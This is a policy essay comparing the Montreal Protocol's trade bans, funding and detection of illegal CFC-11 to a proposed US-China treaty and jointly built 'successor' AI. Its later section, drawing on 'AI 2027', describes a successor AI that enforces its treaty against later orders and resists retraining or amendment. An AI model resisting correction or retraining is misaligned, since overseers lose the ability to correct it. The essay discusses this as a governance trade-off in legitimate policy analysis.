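The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can overcome free-riding. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries negotiated it in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. By 1997, according to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and production was supposed to end everywhere by 2010.

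*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the Montreal Protocol's members made it costly to stay out by banning trade with non-parties in the banned substances and in products containing them. The ban also protected members, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold back into their markets. The threat to restrict trade was credible because members would gain by carrying it out, though they never had to.

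They also made it cheaper to join. Poorer countries got looser limits at first, though they had to reach the same end point. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their compliance costs with money from rich countries, which had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, when its export market was shrinking and the fund offered to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

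Chip controls resemble the simplest Montreal trade ban, on the substance itself. Refusing AI services from non-members, as both MIRI and the middle-power proposal suggest, would be like banning products that contain CFCs. The Montreal negotiators also considered banning goods *made using* CFCs, but dropped the idea after experts called it impracticable. An AI version would be impracticable too, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a car or a drug came from a company that used a forbidden model in its design work.

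The threat to withhold chips could also be less credible. If the two powers stopped buying new AI chips after the swap, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose their largest customers. Refusing to sell to everyone else would then be expensive for their governments, whereas the Montreal members profited from their own ban. The two powers could keep buying chips for the successor, or compensate the suppliers directly.

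Ozone was an easier problem in other ways. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to strong scientific consensus, a link to skin cancer, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett notes that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did, so negotiators mainly had to persuade poorer countries and stop production from moving. No comparable group of countries would give up advanced AI on its own.

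The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements, so the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs opened new markets for them. A joint successor could similarly replace national models if every country could use it cheaply. Hospitals and software companies in Brazil or Kenya might then have little reason to pay for a national model. Cheap access would not persuade a government that wanted its own AI for defence, because it would want independence from the two powers.

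Trade restrictions do not persuade every country to join a treaty. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) lists two other treaties whose members restrict trade with non-parties, one on endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but has not ratified it. A large economy can often tolerate the restrictions, and the countries most able to build a rival to the successor would be among the richest.

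### Banned gas from inside the treaty

The worst known breach of the Montreal Protocol came from a member. Countries had reported that they no longer made CFCs by 2010, and scientists expected atmospheric levels of one of them, CFC-11, to fall faster afterwards. From about 2013 they fell more slowly instead. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2016 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than before, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

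*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then located much of the source. The study combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the winds carrying the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and new production was the likely cause. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says that its investigators had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in Chinese foam factories.

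China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) attributes about 60% of the fall to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. Monitoring stations cover too little of the world to show where the rest occurred.

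The episode was a success for the treaty, but it would be a poor model for policing AI. The gas escaped for about five years before anyone reported it, which is longer than a 36-month handover. Scientists then detected it from stations in neighbouring countries, without needing Beijing's permission. A hidden training run emits nothing that could be detected this way. Late detection was also tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly. NOAA expects the extra CFC-11 to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere, whereas one uncontrolled AI system might cause a catastrophe.

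Universal membership did not give the treaty universal reach, but it did help get China to act. After scientists published the evidence and the members called for action, the Chinese government acted without sanctions or force, because China belonged to the treaty and wanted to be seen to comply. A country that rejected a joint successor's authority would have no such reason to act, and the successor could stop a project there only by cutting off supplies or attacking. Countries' acceptance of the successor therefore affects stability as well as fairness, because without it, finding a project is not enough to end it.

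### Rule by two

A successor built by two powers would hold authority over billions of people whose governments never agreed to it. Writing about trade sanctions for climate policy, Barrett similarly asked who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it. He thought blunt sanctions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might only provoke a trade war. When Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007, many countries without a seat were angry. They wanted to keep the subject in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. The debate ended without a resolution or a statement.

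Supporters of a bilateral successor can reply that outsiders have no say now either. Nobody in Brazil or Nigeria voted for an AI race, and a war or an uncontrolled system would kill people there too. If the danger is real, they gain from a handover even without a seat. This is a fair defence of temporary emergency authority but a weaker defence of permanent authority, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. Benefiting from the successor also does not amount to consent when people can neither refuse the benefit nor remove their rulers.

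The easiest remedy to promise is letting other states join later, but that means little if the successor can no longer change. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* enforces its treaty even against later orders and attempts to retrain it. A country that joined after the swap would be accepting permanent rules written by two others. The designers could instead publish the successor's goals before the swap and set a date for a wider conference to revise them. But the two powers would make the successor resist changes so that neither could corrupt it, and any procedure that let 50 countries amend it would also give a cheater another way to do so.

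Sharing the benefits is another possible remedy. Bostrom argues that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive advantage could distribute the gains more equally than one formed by the winner. The Multilateral Fund is a useful precedent because it paid for particular costs, such as converting a factory. A similar fund could give countries computing time, medical research or compensation for data centres they agreed not to build. But a promise of access is less secure than a payment. Washington showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut foreign users off from American models, and the successor's owners could do the same unless the treaty gave every member a right to its services.

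Giving outsiders seats on the body that controls the successor would answer the complaint most directly. The Multilateral Fund offers a precedent here too. Its executive committee has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from the others, and if they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. The same rule for a joint successor would let outsiders block decisions without letting them outvote the United States and China. It would be too slow for an emergency, so the two powers could keep the right to stop a dangerous project at once if the wider group confirmed the action within, say, 30 days. They could also be required to get the group's consent before giving the successor any new power.

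Negotiators would then have to choose who got the seats. Giving them to states that could wreck the handover, such as France, India, Russia and the chip suppliers, would do most for stability. It would also reward countries that already had leverage and leave out Kenya, Nigeria and most of the world's people. Allotting seats by population or region would be fairer but would do less to win over a government with its own nuclear weapons and data centres. A mixed council could include both groups of states, though it would have more members who might hold out for a better deal. The Multilateral Fund's members have had to agree only about money, whereas neither the United States nor China has ever let a committee of other states share control of a weapon it depends on.
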